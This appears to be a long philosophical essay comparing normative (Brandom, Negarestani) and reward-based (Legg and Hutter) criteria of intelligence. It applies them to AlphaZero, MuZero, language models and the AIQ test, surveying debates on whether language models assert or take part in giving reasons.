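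Whether a speaker is intelligent in this sense doesn't depend on what it is made of. Brandom leaves it to philosophy to say what counts as using concepts, and to science to explain how a particular creature or machine does it. He treats sapience in computers that feel nothing as a possibility worth investigating.

The line between parrot and speaker is vaguer than the example suggests. Brandom requires a speaker to understand "at least some" of a claim's consequences, but doesn't say how many. Suppose a trainer taught the parrot to add "so it's coloured" and "so it's not green". Most of us would still say it had only learned a longer string of sounds. We would hesitate to say that if it could also answer unfamiliar objections and change its mind when the objections were good. The dispute over language models begins at about this point.

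### Negarestani's *Intelligence and Spirit*

The Iranian philosopher Reza Negarestani applied these ideas to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with at least the full range of human abilities. His 2018 book *Intelligence and Spirit* draws mainly on Sellars, Brandom and the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel, according to *Spirit in the Crypt* (Le, 2019). "Spirit" translates Hegel's word *Geist*, which here means something like the shared mind of a community.

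Much of Negarestani's book is a thought experiment about building a mind. He starts with an automaton that has only simple sensors and asks what else it would need. Moynihan (2019), in *The Child Is the Parent of the Geist*, describes how Negarestani adds one ability after another and plans the automaton's education as if it were a child's. The automaton is named Kanzi, after a real bonobo that signed for a stick and a marshmallow and then made itself a dessert. By the end, the imaginary Kanzi can form a view of an objective world and think of itself as "I" or "we".

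Negarestani holds that Kanzi couldn't develop a mind alone, because a mind needs a shared language in which others can correct it. A lone agent could store sentences and act on them, but nobody would ask it for a reason or refuse to accept one. He expects human-level machine intelligence to take the form of many interacting agents, which applies Brandom's idea of scorekeeping to the design of machines.

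Negarestani also requires more of intelligence than taking part in Brandom's basic game. An intelligent agent has a conception of what it is and changes itself in light of it, which leads to a new conception to work from. It can therefore revise the standards by which it judges its own thinking. In *The Labor of the Inhuman II* (2014), Negarestani had already described people revising the links between their old and new commitments until no fixed image remained of what humans were "supposed to be". Scientists revise their standards on a small scale when they decide that a kind of evidence they used to accept is no longer good enough. They change what counts as a good move in the game and give reasons for the change.

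In a conversation with the book's editor, Robin Mackay, when it came out, Negarestani put problem-solving at the bottom of a hierarchy. Mind is above it and makes the world intelligible, and intelligence is above mind and decides what to do with a mind. Negarestani doubted that adding more learning algorithms to the bottom level would produce standards for judging and revising beliefs. But when asked whether statistics and computation could capture our use of concepts, Negarestani said yes, as long as researchers combined several levels of description and models of computation. The objection is to a particular kind of AI theory, and a machine could still meet the criterion.

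### Negarestani on induction and reward

Negarestani argues at greatest length against the theory that intelligence is prediction from past data, with a preference for simple hypotheses. The purest form of this theory is Solomonoff induction, AIXI's prediction method, which gives more weight to patterns that shorter programs can generate.

One of Negarestani's arguments comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who invented the word "grue" for things that are green if someone observes them before a certain date and blue otherwise. Until that date, every green emerald we find is also grue, so the evidence supports "All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are grue" equally well. "Green" looks simpler, but in a language that had "grue" and its opposite "bleen" as its basic words, "green" would need the longer definition. Simplicity therefore depends on the choice of language, just as it depends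 on the choice of reference machine. Negarestani concludes that simplicity is a useful tool, but that how to apply it depends on context and can't be reduced to a formula. That seems right about close cases, though Goodman explains our preference for "green" by our past use of the word, which sounds more like a habit than a reason.

Hilary Putnam offers another argument. For any program that predicts the next digit in a string of 0s and 1s, we can write a second program that runs the first and always prints the digit the first rates less likely. The resulting string follows a definite rule, but the predictor gets every digit wrong, however long the string is. So no predictor that a computer can run will learn every pattern that a computer can produce. Sterkenburg (2026) describes this as a fundamental conflict between two things we want from a universal predictor. Solomonoff's method avoids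 the problem only because no computer can run it in full.

Putnam's result undermines the idea that a universal learning machine is just an engineering problem, but it doesn't support defining intelligence as giving reasons rather than maximizing reward. Negarestani's proposed remedy is a mind that combines several methods of reasoning. If a computer could run that mind, someone could construct a string that it would fail to predict too.

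Negarestani also argues that the theory is circular. Solomonoff proved that preferring short programs leads to the truth in the long run, which looks like a proof of Occam's razor. Negarestani objects that the proof assumes a computable process could have produced the data, so it shows only that methods which assume a computable world work well in a computable world.

The book discusses reward more briefly. In a passage Moynihan quotes, it says that having a mind takes more than the drive to "amass as much reward as possible", just as it takes more than survival. Moynihan adds that people who equate intelligence with maximizing something end up fearing a machine that turns everything into paperclips. By the normative criterion, a system that could never ask whether paperclips were worth making would lack part of intelligence, however well it made them.

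Legg and Hutter answer that the reward can stand for anything, including success in argument, and that an agent that abandons its reward to pursue something else has done worse. Whether this answer works depends on whether choosing goals is part of intelligence. If a chess master gives up chess for medicine because medicine helps more people, Negarestani would consider the choice a sign of intelligence, but under Legg and Hutter's formula it would count as one only if the master's environment rewarded medicine.

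### AlphaZero and MuZero under the normative criterion

Brandom compares asserting to castling in chess, as both are moves in games with rules. AlphaZero can castle, and we can judge its moves as legal or illegal and as good or bad. It plays far better than any human, but it makes no assertions. Castling affects what a player may do later, since nobody can castle twice in a game, but it doesn't commit the player to the truth of any claim.

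The closest AlphaZero comes to making a claim is its estimate of how the game will end. An output of 0.9 resembles the statement "I'm probably going to win". The estimate can be wrong, and training corrects it using the actual result. It also affects play, because the search uses it to choose a move. This is more than the parrot can do. But AlphaZero has no way to defend the estimate. Its network takes only a board position as input, so no one can give it an objection. If a grandmaster shows that its plan has a flaw, AlphaZero will evaluate the position as before, unless its search finds the same line. Training changes its weights, which is different from withdrawing a claim because someone has given a reason against it.

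Spectators say things like "AlphaZero thinks White is better". They are keeping score on its behalf, and they must also supply the reasons, usually by playing through the lines it searched. This is harmless and often useful, but it doesn't make AlphaZero a participant in giving and asking for reasons, just as reading a thermometer aloud doesn't make the thermometer one.

The same judgment applies to MuZero. It learns its own model, which makes it more flexible, but the model's internal states don't have to represent anything that MuZero could assert or someone else could deny.

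Neither program can question the aim of winning. A human player can let a child win, agree to a draw because a friend is unwell or decide that the tournament isn't worth the effort. In each case the player considers whether to act on the desire to win. AlphaZero's makers trained it to win, and it cannot represent any other aim, let alone prefer one.

*A Brandom-ian view of Reinforcement Learning towards strong-AI* (Sarkar, 2018) sorts the agents in Brandom's philosophy into three grades. Simple performers respond reliably to what they encounter. Rational beings can play the game of giving and asking for reasons. Logical beings can also state the rules of the game, using words such as "if" and "is committed to". AlphaZero and MuZero are simple performers. They share that grade with a thermometer because the criterion doesn't take playing strength into account.

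The trained chess network also ranks low on the universal reading of the reward criterion, but there it ranks low because it can only play chess. A version that mastered every game ever invented would rank higher under the reward criterion but no higher under the normative one.

### Brandom's game as a learning problem

Sarkar's main aim was to show that reinforcement learning could be adapted to play Brandom's game, in which making one claim obliges the player to accept others. In Sarkar's example, signing a job offer commits you to coming to work at nine and wearing a bow tie. The argument depends on comparing this network of obligations to a policy, and the environment's rules of change to the social practice, such as employment, that gives the obligations their meaning. To represent the policy as a network, Sarkar pairs each situation with the action the policy chooses there, and draws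 an arrow from one pair to another if the environment can move from the first situation to the second.

Sarkar calls the two structures equivalent, but they differ in at least two ways. Someone who signs the contract takes on both obligations, the nine o'clock start and the bow tie, whereas an environment that can move from one situation to either of two others will move to only one of them. More seriously, an employee who oversleeps was still supposed to be there at nine, but the arrows in Sarkar's diagram show only what can happen next. They can't show that something ought to have happened but didn't.

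Sarkar then redesigns a learning algorithm called A3C, in which several copies of an agent learn in parallel. Each copy has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. In the new version, any member of a population can play either role, and the program picks one member as actor and another as critic. Suppose the critic estimates 0.5 in future reward from the current situation. The actor's move brings a reward of 0.2 and leads to a situation where the critic estimates 0.6. If delayed rewards aren't discounted, the result is 0.3 above the critic's first estimate (0.2 + 0.6 − 0.5). The program uses this difference to correct that estimate and to make the actor more likely to repeat the move.

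This captures one feature of Brandom's game, that participants both make moves and judge the moves of others. But Sarkar's critic judges only whether an action brought more reward than expected. It never asks for a reason, and the actor has no means of giving one. Sarkar leaves commitments and entitlements for designers to add in each application. Sarkar suggests supplying words like "if" through a more general kind of value estimate, which could answer questions such as "If I do this, will that happen?", but leaves the details to future work. The proposal consists of definitions, diagrams and pseudocode (an outline of a program), with no experiment or working system. It shows that someone can describe learning agents in Brandom's vocabulary, but not that such agents would give reasons.

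### Human language, clever animals and the missing number

Critics can object that the normative criterion simply rewards resemblance to talkative humans. Its defenders answer that any symbols will do, because what matters is their role in reasoning. Brandom introduces the game of giving and asking for reasons with plain counters, which become sentences only because of the rules for playing them. Negarestani goes further and expects artificial languages to surpass natural ones. In the conversation with Mackay, Negarestani mocks testing an AGI by whether it can make coffee that tastes good to people, because that makes human tastes a standard for all minds.

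The reply is convincing in principle but hard to apply, because we can recognize an unfamiliar system's moves as claims and challenges only by comparing them with our own. A society of machines might therefore exchange reasons in a form that we would take for noise. Negarestani raises this worry too when he asks whether we are projecting our image onto the universe, a question he thinks AGI research has neglected.

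A second objection is that the criterion excludes clever animals, such as Silver and colleagues' nut-hoarding squirrel, whose intelligence it seems strange to deny. McDowell grants that an animal fleeing a predator is doing what makes sense in its situation, and that we rightly explain its behaviour by what it sees and wants. But he argues that the animal doesn't respond to the predator *as* a reason to flee, even though it is one. To do that, the animal would have to step back from its inclination to run and ask whether it should. McDowell thinks that only language makes this possible, because being able to say how things are lets you step back from them and consider what to do about them.

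McDowell does little to prove this last point. Perhaps some animals can weigh up an inclination without words, and observation might tell us more about that than philosophy can. His answer is also better as an account of rationality than of intelligence, since most people would call the squirrel intelligent whether or not it can question its inclinations. Negarestani avoids the problem by accepting that intelligent *behaviour* is common in nature and counting only creatures that reason as intelligent in a higher sense. So the normative criterion is most plausible as a claim about general intelligence, and it does little to rank squirrels, crows and chess programs against one another.

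Finally, the criterion yields no number, whereas Legg and Hutter's formula in principle gives every agent a score. Negarestani accepts this and calls mindedness "qualitative, not quantitative". Having a mind depends on how an agent's abilities fit together, which counting them won't reveal. Moynihan makes a related point by quoting the philosopher Robert Pippin, who observes that priests, knights and citizens aren't natural kinds. Being a citizen is a status with rights and duties, so it makes little sense to measure it with a number.

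A status can still have degrees, and a criterion that can't compare two systems is of little use in choosing between them. Brandom's layers and Sarkar's three grades at least provide a rough order. Researchers can also measure parts of the practice, such as how often a system stands by the reasons it gives or withdraws a claim after a good objection. They would still have to decide how to combine these measurements into a single score. Legg and Hutter face a similar decision when they choose a reference machine, so their formula's advantage in precision is smaller than it looks.

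## Whether language models take part in giving reasons

A language model can make all five moves in Ana and Ben's conversation about the swatch. Given a photograph of the cloth, it can claim that the cloth is red, point to the normal light when asked how it can tell, and take the claim back when told that the lamp is red. AlphaZero can't make any of these moves. Philosophers who accept the normative criterion disagree about whether this difference ranks language models far above AlphaZero.

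Writers on this question mostly agree about what language models do, but disagree about whether that behaviour is enough to make a claim or whether a speaker also needs something that no behaviour can supply. Some hold that language models don't take part in giving reasons at all. Others think the models take part without being responsible for what they say, or even that a system that feels nothing could understand its own words.

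### Following a rule and merely fitting it

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein distinguished between following a rule and merely acting in accordance with it. For example, a man who has never heard of Lent might eat no meat for forty days because his butcher is on holiday. He does what the fast requires, but he isn't keeping it, and he wouldn't break it by eating a steak. *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"* (Sambrotta, 2026) defends an earlier paper that applied this distinction to language models. On this view, what the models write fits the patterns of good reasoning, but the rules of reasoning don't bind them, just as the fast doesn't bind the man.

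Brandom calls the theory that following a rule is just behaving regularly "regularism". If it were right, nobody could make the same mistake regularly, because whatever a person regularly did would be the rule. On an opposite theory, we follow a rule by consulting an explicit statement of it. But then we would need a second rule to interpret the statement, a third to interpret the second, and so on forever. Brandom instead holds that rules exist in a practice, where people treat some of what they and others do as correct and some as incorrect.

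Children learn to take part in giving reasons by being corrected. When a girl points at a fox and says "dog", her father treats her as having said something false that she ought to take back, rather than merely discouraging the sound. Sambrotta argues that nothing in a language model's training resembles this. Pretraining teaches the model which words tend to follow which, and later training on human feedback only adjusts those statistics. The finished model may offer reasons, respond to challenges and retract what it said, but Sambrotta considers all this a simulation of assertion and calls the results "degenerate speech acts", because they have the form of assertions but nobody takes on the commitments that come with them. Similarly, a passer-by with no authority can say the right words to pronounce a couple married, but the couple remains unmarried.

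Sambrotta is also sympathetic to the idea that people who talk to chatbots are playing make-believe, like a child who pretends a banana is a phone. That seems wrong about ordinary use, because the child doesn't expect to reach her grandmother, whereas someone who asks a chatbot which train to catch will probably go to the station at the time it gives.

The account of training is the weakest part of the argument. When a checker rewards correct solutions, training can make a model more likely to produce a solution that is rare in human writing, so "which words tend to follow which" is a poor description of what the model has learned. More generally, leaving attitudes and intentions out of a description of a mechanism doesn't show that they are absent. *Denotation Without Answerability*, a blog post on the same dispute, points out that we could describe the firing of neurons in a human brain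 without mentioning either, and yet people have both.

Sambrotta could give up the claims about statistics and still say that a language model isn't bound by what it writes. The 2026 article *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* uses the work of the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas to make roughly this argument. It holds that chatbots adapt to what users type, but don't reflect on norms and change their behavior because of them. We then need to know what binds a speaker. The girl who called the fox a dog also began by making sounds that pleased her parents, and at some point she became answerable for what she said.

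### Answering for a claim

One argument against counting language models as giving reasons rests on responsibility. Most writers on AI ethics think machines can't be held morally responsible for their actions. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, combine this with Brandom's view that asserting something is an action for which the speaker must answer. On their argument, machines can't assert anything, so a machine's output by itself gives us no more reason to believe something than a parrot's squawk does.

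If a parrot reliably squawks at red things, its squawk is evidence that something red is nearby, but we reason from the fact that it squawked. When Ana says that the cloth is red, we can use her claim itself as a premise, and ask her to defend it if it causes trouble.

Sparrow and Flenady call this difference the testimony gap. They think a person who vouches for the machine can hide the gap but never close it, because that person must still answer for what the machine puts out. Suppose a doctor relies on a program's reading of an X-ray and the reading turns out to be wrong. Pointing to the program's reading may excuse the doctor, but to justify the diagnosis, the doctor would have to give reasons for trusting the program, such as its record on earlier X-rays. People rarely notice the gap because somebody, perhaps a manufacturer or a regulator, has usually vouched for a machine before they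 use it.

Sparrow and Flenady think a machine can't be responsible because we hold someone responsible only if we can imagine them feeling remorse. We tell remorse from mere irritation by a person's face and voice, and they doubt we could make sense of the claim that something like a filing cabinet felt sorry. They add that their argument doesn't depend on this explanation and works equally well for readers who have another reason to deny that machines are responsible.

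Part of Sparrow and Flenady's case is that ChatGPT can't act on what it says. Brandom imagines a two-year-old who walks into a room and announces that the house is on fire, but doesn't try to grab a favourite toy and flee. The child can't mean it, because she doesn't know what the words commit her to doing. In the same way, Sparrow and Flenady write, ChatGPT can report that red things are coloured and can't also be green, but it can't stop when a traffic light turns red.

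That was a fair point about a chatbot, but it doesn't apply to an agent. A language model in a harness can say that a program has a fault in its twelfth line and then rewrite that line. If it reports the fault but changes nothing, we can criticize it for not acting on what it said. Acting isn't sufficient either, since AlphaZero only acts and never makes a claim. So the argument has to rest on responsibility alone.

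Here it may require too much. When Ana learns about the lamp, she has to defend her claim or drop it, and if she makes the same mistake often, Ben will stop relying on her. Nobody expects her to feel remorse. Sparrow and Flenady anticipate this objection and answer that we do judge claims morally, since people feel ashamed of missing an obvious detail and professions punish their members for gross errors. That is true of some claims, but it doesn't show that a speaker must be able to feel shame to claim that a piece of cloth was red.

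Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, rejects the premise that machines can't be responsible. On this account, an AI system is accountable if it is committed strongly enough to the relevant norms, and researchers could test this by experiment. The system needs to be able to keep performing as well as its resources allow by making appropriate changes to itself. If Fleig-Goldstein is right, the answer could differ from one system to the next. Sparrow and Flenady would presumably object that a system could be committed to a norm and still have nothing to lose by violating it.

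Our intuitions understandably fail here. The forum post *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?* observes that before language models existed, anything that could speak and reason could also answer for what it said. Nobody therefore had to decide which of these abilities made an utterance an assertion.

### Who keeps the score

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, gives the most uncompromising denial that language models take part in giving reasons. Fenoglio argues that only the person keeps score in a conversation with a language model. The model supplies possible moves. The person decides what they count as, including whether they are correct, and bears the consequences of relying on them. An output that no human reads has no standing in the conversation.

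According to Fenoglio, better models won't change any of this. Having a commitment means occupying a position among people who can challenge you, penalize you and withdraw your right to a claim. It isn't an ability, so no test could detect it. Some experiments suggest that models can report on their own internal states, though unreliably. Fenoglio says that even reliable reports would be like readings from a gauge, unless others could hold the model to them. Giving a machine a richer internal model of the world wouldn't help either, because that model would be a representation, and people would still decide what it meant and whether it was good enough. That would apply to MuZero's learned model as much as to anything inside a chatbot.

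This makes the position very hard to refute, which is partly a weakness. Suppose one language model writes a program, a second objects that it will fail on an empty file, and the first accepts the objection and repairs the program. A person sees only the finished version. Under Fenoglio's third condition, the objection had no standing because no person read it. Yet it did what an objection is supposed to do, since it identified a consequence that the first model had missed, and the first model changed its answer because of it. Fenoglio would say that the exchange gets whatever standing it has from the person who eventually checks the result. But people often exchange reasons in private, and we don't usually think that those reasons need to be checked by someone else to have standing.

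Fenoglio relies on Wittgenstein's point that no fact about an isolated system settles which rules it is following, but the same is true of an isolated human being. On Brandom's account, people have their standing because other people recognize it. In one of his examples, which Sparrow and Flenady repeat, I am a good chess player only if the players I consider good also consider me good. The example fits AlphaZero poorly, because its moves would have been just as good if no grandmaster had recognized it. Still, recognition may well be what makes someone a speaker. If so, a society could extend it to machines, as the law has extended the ability to make contracts to companies. Fenoglio leaves open whether some future institution might give machines the right position. The claim that language models don't take part in giving reasons would then describe our present arrangements, which could change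 even if the machines stayed the same.

### Taking part without being responsible

In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton argues that language models take part in linguistic practice, using a conversation about Paris as an example. A user asks a chatbot what Paris is known for, and it mentions the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre. When the user explains that he meant Paris, Texas, the chatbot apologizes and describes the town's replica of the Eiffel Tower. The model responded to what the user said, repaired a misunderstanding and corrected itself, and the conversation continued successfully. Leighton considers those abilities enough for taking part in linguistic practice.

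Leighton distinguishes norm-sensitivity, the ability to track norms and adjust to them through learned patterns of behaviour, from norm-responsibility, the ability to recognize *oneself* as bound by them. If a responsible speaker's claim conflicts with the evidence, she recognizes that the mistake was hers, and others can blame her for it. Leighton thinks that language models are remarkably sensitive to norms but not responsible at all, and that the difference is one of kind, so no increase in sensitivity would make them responsible. A model's statements can function as claims in a conversation, but the commitments belong to the people who developed, deployed or relied on the model.

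The evidence that language models don't take part in giving reasons comes mainly from what happens after a conversation ends. A model may apologize and agree when a user tells it that the capital of Australia is Canberra, not Sydney, then say Sydney again in a new conversation. It may also reason that an action is right, then reach the opposite conclusion when someone words the same dilemma differently, and show no discomfort. We would expect a person who did that to explain what had changed. Leighton argues that giving a model a memory of earlier conversations doesn't solve the problem, because the model could retrieve its old statement and still treat it as just another piece of text. To take responsibility for the statement, the model would have to recognize it as its own and then defend, revise or retract it.

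This describes a real weakness well, but it's less clear that the weakness is a difference in kind. Leighton says that better training won't remove it, because it marks a conceptual distinction between a tool and an agent. But Leighton also limits the analysis to current systems, and traces the weakness to their lack of stable mechanisms for keeping commitments. Engineers could build such mechanisms, such as a harness that records everything a model asserts, checks new statements against the record, and makes the model resolve any conflict before it continues. The model would then behave like a speaker who stands by her word. We could still ask whether it felt bound, but that would be a question about its self-awareness.

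Forgetting a commitment is also different from never having made one. A person with severe amnesia may accept a correction on Monday and repeat the mistake on Tuesday, but she still accepted it. Likewise, a model that has agreed about Canberra can usually reason from that fact for the rest of the conversation. The reset does show how briefly the commitment lasts, which matters because other people need to rely on what a speaker has said, and they can't rely much on a commitment that ends with the conversation.

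Sambrotta rejects any halfway position of this sort, in particular one proposed by the philosophers Williams and Bayne. They describe what chatbots do as *proto-assertion*, something between noise and assertion, like the speech of a child who has only begun to learn a language. Sambrotta objects that a child already has some sense of what follows from what, while a language model picks up only which words go together. But we know that a child has begun to understand "dog" because she starts to use the word correctly and accepts correction when she doesn't. If the same evidence doesn't count for a machine, Sambrotta needs to say what other evidence we have for the child. A better objection to the comparison is that the child is becoming a full speaker because each correction changes her, whereas a language model in use may be corrected many times on the same point without learning from it.

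Doug Belshaw's post *LLMs are "in the game, even if they're not strictly playing it"* takes its title from the philosopher Pete Wolfendale's description of the intermediate position. Wolfendale compares a model's output to a rumour, which we can understand, doubt and try to trace to its source even though no single person means it. Critics who call the output meaningless object that the model has never encountered the things it writes about. Wolfendale replies that most of us have never encountered a black hole either, but we can talk about black holes because we defer to people who study them. A model trained on what those people wrote may pick up some of the same connection to the world.

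The comparison with rumour works well for a single unprompted sentence. It works less well for a conversation, because a language model, unlike a rumour, can reply when someone asks what supports its claim. A sceptic can call the reply a second rumour, and will sometimes be right, but a series of replies that fit together and meet each new objection is not much like a rumour. Wolfendale himself distinguishes people from current models on this point, because others can ask us for our reasons and their questions can change what we think.

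In *Computation and its Connotations*, a review of a book on language models, Wolfendale explains Sellars's distinction between three kinds of move in language. The distinction helps to compare reinforcement-learning agents with language models. We move from perception to language when we look out of the window and say that it's raining, from one sentence to another when we make an inference, and from language to action when we hear that it's raining and pick up an umbrella. A speaker doesn't need all three for every word. A blind biologist may be unable to recognize a tiger on sight, but must know that tigers are animals. Inference matters most because it connects perception and action.

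By this account, a language model without a harness can move from one sentence to another that follows from it, but it lacks perception and action. AlphaZero has something like both, since it takes in a position and puts out a move, but nothing in between is a sentence that could be a reason for another.

### Concepts without feelings

On the affirmative view, a language model could have concepts in the full sense, whether or not it feels anything. Sambrotta cites Ryan Simonelli's 2026 article *Sapience without sentience* as a proposal of this kind. Brandom had already separated having concepts from feeling in principle, and an inferentialist can build on that separation. Suppose that having the concept *red* means having mastered the role of "red" in reasoning: what follows from calling something red, what supports it and what it rules out. People display that mastery whenever they write,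 so a system could learn it from text. If it did, it would have the concept, and we could conclude this without knowing what, if anything, the system felt.

A lack of senses wouldn't by itself prevent a language model from having a great many concepts, even though it has never seen red. *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024), by the philosopher David Chalmers, considers an imaginary being that can think and exchange words but has no senses. Chalmers argues that it could acquire many concepts through language, including those of water and Barack Obama, just as many people have learned about Obama only from newspapers and conversation. Wolfendale's blind biologist supports the same conclusion. Chalmers doesn't claim that actual language models can think.

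A harder objection is that knowing what a claim commits you to is different from being committed. An expert on canon law might know exactly what Lent requires and never fast. Similarly, a system might know everything that follows from "The swatch is red" without committing itself to anything by writing it. Here the affirmative answer conflicts most directly with Sparrow and Flenady. If a speaker has to be responsible for her claims, and only a creature that can feel remorse can be responsible, then sapience does need sentience. Defenders of the affirmative answer must therefore say that making a claim requires only a more limited responsibility, which consists of defending the claim, drawing its consequences and withdrawing it when necessary. The case of Ana suggests that this is reasonable, but it makes the answer depend on how consistently a system does these things, which only experiments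 can establish.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend an even stronger view. *Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever, 2025) starts from everyday observations of what ChatGPT does, such as answering questions. It then adds assumptions about how mental abilities are connected, for example that nobody can answer a question without understanding it, and concludes that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. Leighton writes that most parties to the debate agree that language models have no mental states, so Cappelen and Dever are an exception. Their argument doesn't rely on commitment and entitlement, so a reader could accept it and still reject the normative criterion. A reader who accepts the criterion could also object that describing ChatGPT's output as answers assumes too much.

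The claim that language models take part in giving reasons is easy to confuse with a more modest one, that inferentialism is the best theory of how they handle meaning, better than theories that begin with the relation between words and things. The modest claim has some plausibility, since a model learns how pieces of text relate to one another and has no other access to the things they describe. But it is only about which theory fits the models' output, and a theory could fit that output even if the models gave no reasons, just as a theory of harmony may perfectly describe what a music box plays without making the box a musician. Sambrotta and Fenoglio are both inferentialists, and both conclude that language models assert nothing.

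Wolfendale, also an inferentialist, points out another gap. Word2Vec, an early language program, represented each word as a list of numbers. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gave roughly "queen". This result captures a relation between words, but inferentialism begins with whole sentences, because only a sentence can be true or serve as a reason. To show that a model had mastered inference, we would have to show that it could infer what follows from "The king is dead", not just relate "king" to "queen".

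### How each answer ranks the systems

If language models assert nothing, they rank equally with AlphaZero and MuZero as what Sarkar calls simple performers, along with the thermometer and the parrot. Language models simulate the exchange of reasons and AlphaZero doesn't, but on this view the difference doesn't affect their rank, because simulating a commitment doesn't amount to making even a small one.

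The chess network that beat Stockfish can only play chess, while a single language model can translate a letter, repair a program and explain a tax form. If the two tie because neither takes part in giving reasons, then taking part can't explain this difference, or why one language model can do more than another. Fenoglio accepts something close to this in saying that the asymmetry between people and models is the same at every level of capability. A defender might answer that the criterion was only meant to define what a thinker is, not to predict what machines can do. That answer is consistent, but the criterion was supposed to be about *general* intelligence, and on this reading a machine could become able to do every task that people can do without gaining any.

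Leighton's answer breaks the tie by placing language models above AlphaZero, which has none of the three abilities in the Paris example because nobody can tell it anything. People rank above both because they are also responsible for their claims.

The ranking depends slightly on which norms we include. Training pushes AlphaZero towards good moves, and its search considers only legal ones, so it arguably tracks the norms of chess. If those norms count, game agents are sensitive to norms too, and language models rank higher because they track many more. The ranking would then measure breadth, which is close to what the universal reading of the reward criterion measures. However, Leighton means the norms of language and inference, and AlphaZero tracks none of these.

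If language models do take part in giving reasons, the order stays the same except that they move up to join people. In Sarkar's scheme they would enter at the top, among the logical beings, because they can use "if" and can say what someone else is committed to. They seem to have skipped the middle grade, which is for creatures that exchange reasons but can't talk about doing so. Sarkar notes that some of Brandom's critics doubt whether anything could belong to the middle grade alone. Language models can't settle that doubt, because they learned "if" from the same text as everything else.

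AlphaProof combines the two kinds of system, so it is hard to classify as either. Each line of a proof is a reason for a later one, and a program rejects any line that doesn't follow. In one respect, then, AlphaProof answers challenges more strictly than any chatbot. But the inferences in such proofs are formal, which means that every premise is stated. Most everyday reasoning relies instead on what words mean, as when we go straight from "It's Tuesday today" to "It will be Wednesday tomorrow". If someone objects to such an inference, we may have to reconsider what the words mean. Wolfendale's example is physicists' discovery that something could be both a particle and a wave, which changed what followed from calling it either. A proof checker can't raise that kind of objection, so on the intermediate answer AlphaProof would probably rank above AlphaZero and below a language model that could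 discuss whether the axioms were worth accepting.

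## Whether the trained system or its learning method is scored

People use the name "AlphaZero" both for a chess network that can't play Go and for the training method that produced champions at chess, shogi and Go. *Přehled přístupů k vyhodnocování inteligence umělých systémů* (Vadinský, 2018), a Czech survey of ways to evaluate AI, gives chess programs as the typical example of narrow AI because they fail at any other task. A few lines later, the survey credits AlphaZero with features of general AI because it mastered all three games by playing against itself. Both judgments are reasonable, but the first applies to a finished program and the second to a training method.

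Legg and Hutter's formula can score either the trained system or its learning method, because any rule for turning a history into an action counts as an agent. The finished chess network is such a rule, and so is the training method if it starts with random weights and keeps adjusting them as the history grows. A frozen system, whose weights no longer change, and the learning method that produced it are therefore separate agents with separate scores.

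The difference would matter less if success at one hard task were good evidence of general ability. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) proves that no single deterministic environment is a good measure of intelligence. One reason to doubt such a measure is that the same actions always bring the same results in a deterministic environment, so a machine could replay the best player's recorded actions and collect the same reward without observing anything.

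In *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011), Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber proposed a way to score learning and non-learning systems on the same scale. Each agent gets a fixed amount of time in an environment, split into a learning phase, when rewards don't count, and an evaluation phase, when they do. The agent decides when to switch and can't switch back. A system that doesn't learn can go straight to evaluation, while a slow learner can practise for most of its time. If improvement were scored instead, an agent could look like a fast learner by deliberately playing badly at the start. Legg and Hutter's formula has no practice phase, so any reward an agent misses while learning lowers its score.

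### What each learning method needs

AlphaZero's learning method doesn't fit Legg and Hutter's setting, because it needs the game's rules in order to search ahead and play both sides of its training games. In the formal setting, an agent can find out what an action does only by taking it, and any opponent is part of the environment. The formula is meant to measure, in large part, an agent's ability to work out how its environment behaves, but AlphaZero's programmers gave it that information in the rules.

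MuZero comes much closer, since it learns its own model. But it trains on a vast number of games, each of which starts afresh, whereas the formula gives an agent one continuous life. Suppose an agent that goes through the wrong one of two doors will never receive another reward. MuZero would soon learn to avoid that door over many restarted games, but in a single life it couldn't try again after choosing wrong.

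This mismatch disappears if the environment does the restarting. An Atari console that begins a new game after every loss is a single environment whose history contains thousands of games. MuZero's slow learning is a more general handicap. It would usually need far more than ten steps to work out what to do, and in an environment where the reward for success halves at every step, even a ten-step delay loses more than 99.9% of the reward.

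A language model in use has frozen weights, but unlike the chess network, it can still learn from the text it is given. Suppose we tell it to press A or B, and we report the reward after each press. If A has given a reward of 0 four times and B has given a reward of 1 twice, those results are now part of the text the model has to continue, and a good model will press B. Its score as an agent includes what it learns this way. It keeps what it learned only while the results remain in its text, unless a harness saves them.

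### The AIQ test

Legg and Veness built the AIQ test to compare learning agents in practice. Its environments are random programs in a language called BF (short for Brainfuck), which has only eight symbols. They added one symbol that ends a program and another that produces a random value. Their software picks symbols at random until it picks the one that ends the program, so short programs appear more often than long ones. This gives simple environments more weight without anyone having to calculate Kolmogorov complexity, which saves a lot of computation. An older test, the C-test, had to run more than two trillion programs to find the complexity of a single program with 15 symbols.

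In the standard version, the agent chooses among five actions. At each step, the program runs with the agent's past actions as input. The program's first two outputs become the reward, from −100 to 100, and the observation. An agent's AIQ is its average reward over a large sample of programs, usually 10,000.

The software runs each program twice, the second time with every reward reversed in sign. Any agent whose actions don't depend on its rewards therefore scores zero, including one that acts at random. If an agent always presses the third button, and a program gives a reward of 40 for that, the agent gains 40 a step in one run and loses 40 a step in the other. AlphaZero's chess network takes in only a board position, and MuZero's networks choose moves from recent observations, so with frozen weights they would score zero however we connected them to the five buttons. A frozen language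 model could score above zero, because its input can include its past rewards.

Legg and Veness compared six agents. One acts at random. Freq tracks the average reward for each action and ignores what it observes. Three others are versions of Q-learning, a standard method that stores an estimate of future reward for every action in every situation. Q(0) is the basic version, Q(λ) also passes credit back to earlier actions, and HLQ(λ) sets its own learning rate. MC-AIXI, a rough approximation of AIXI that a computer can run, learns a model of its environment and plans by simulating what might happen next. Given 100,000 steps in each environment, the six ranked in the order listed here, from lowest to highest. In shorter trials the learners scored lower, and MC-AIXI fell behind some of the simpler methods because it was slow to learn its model.

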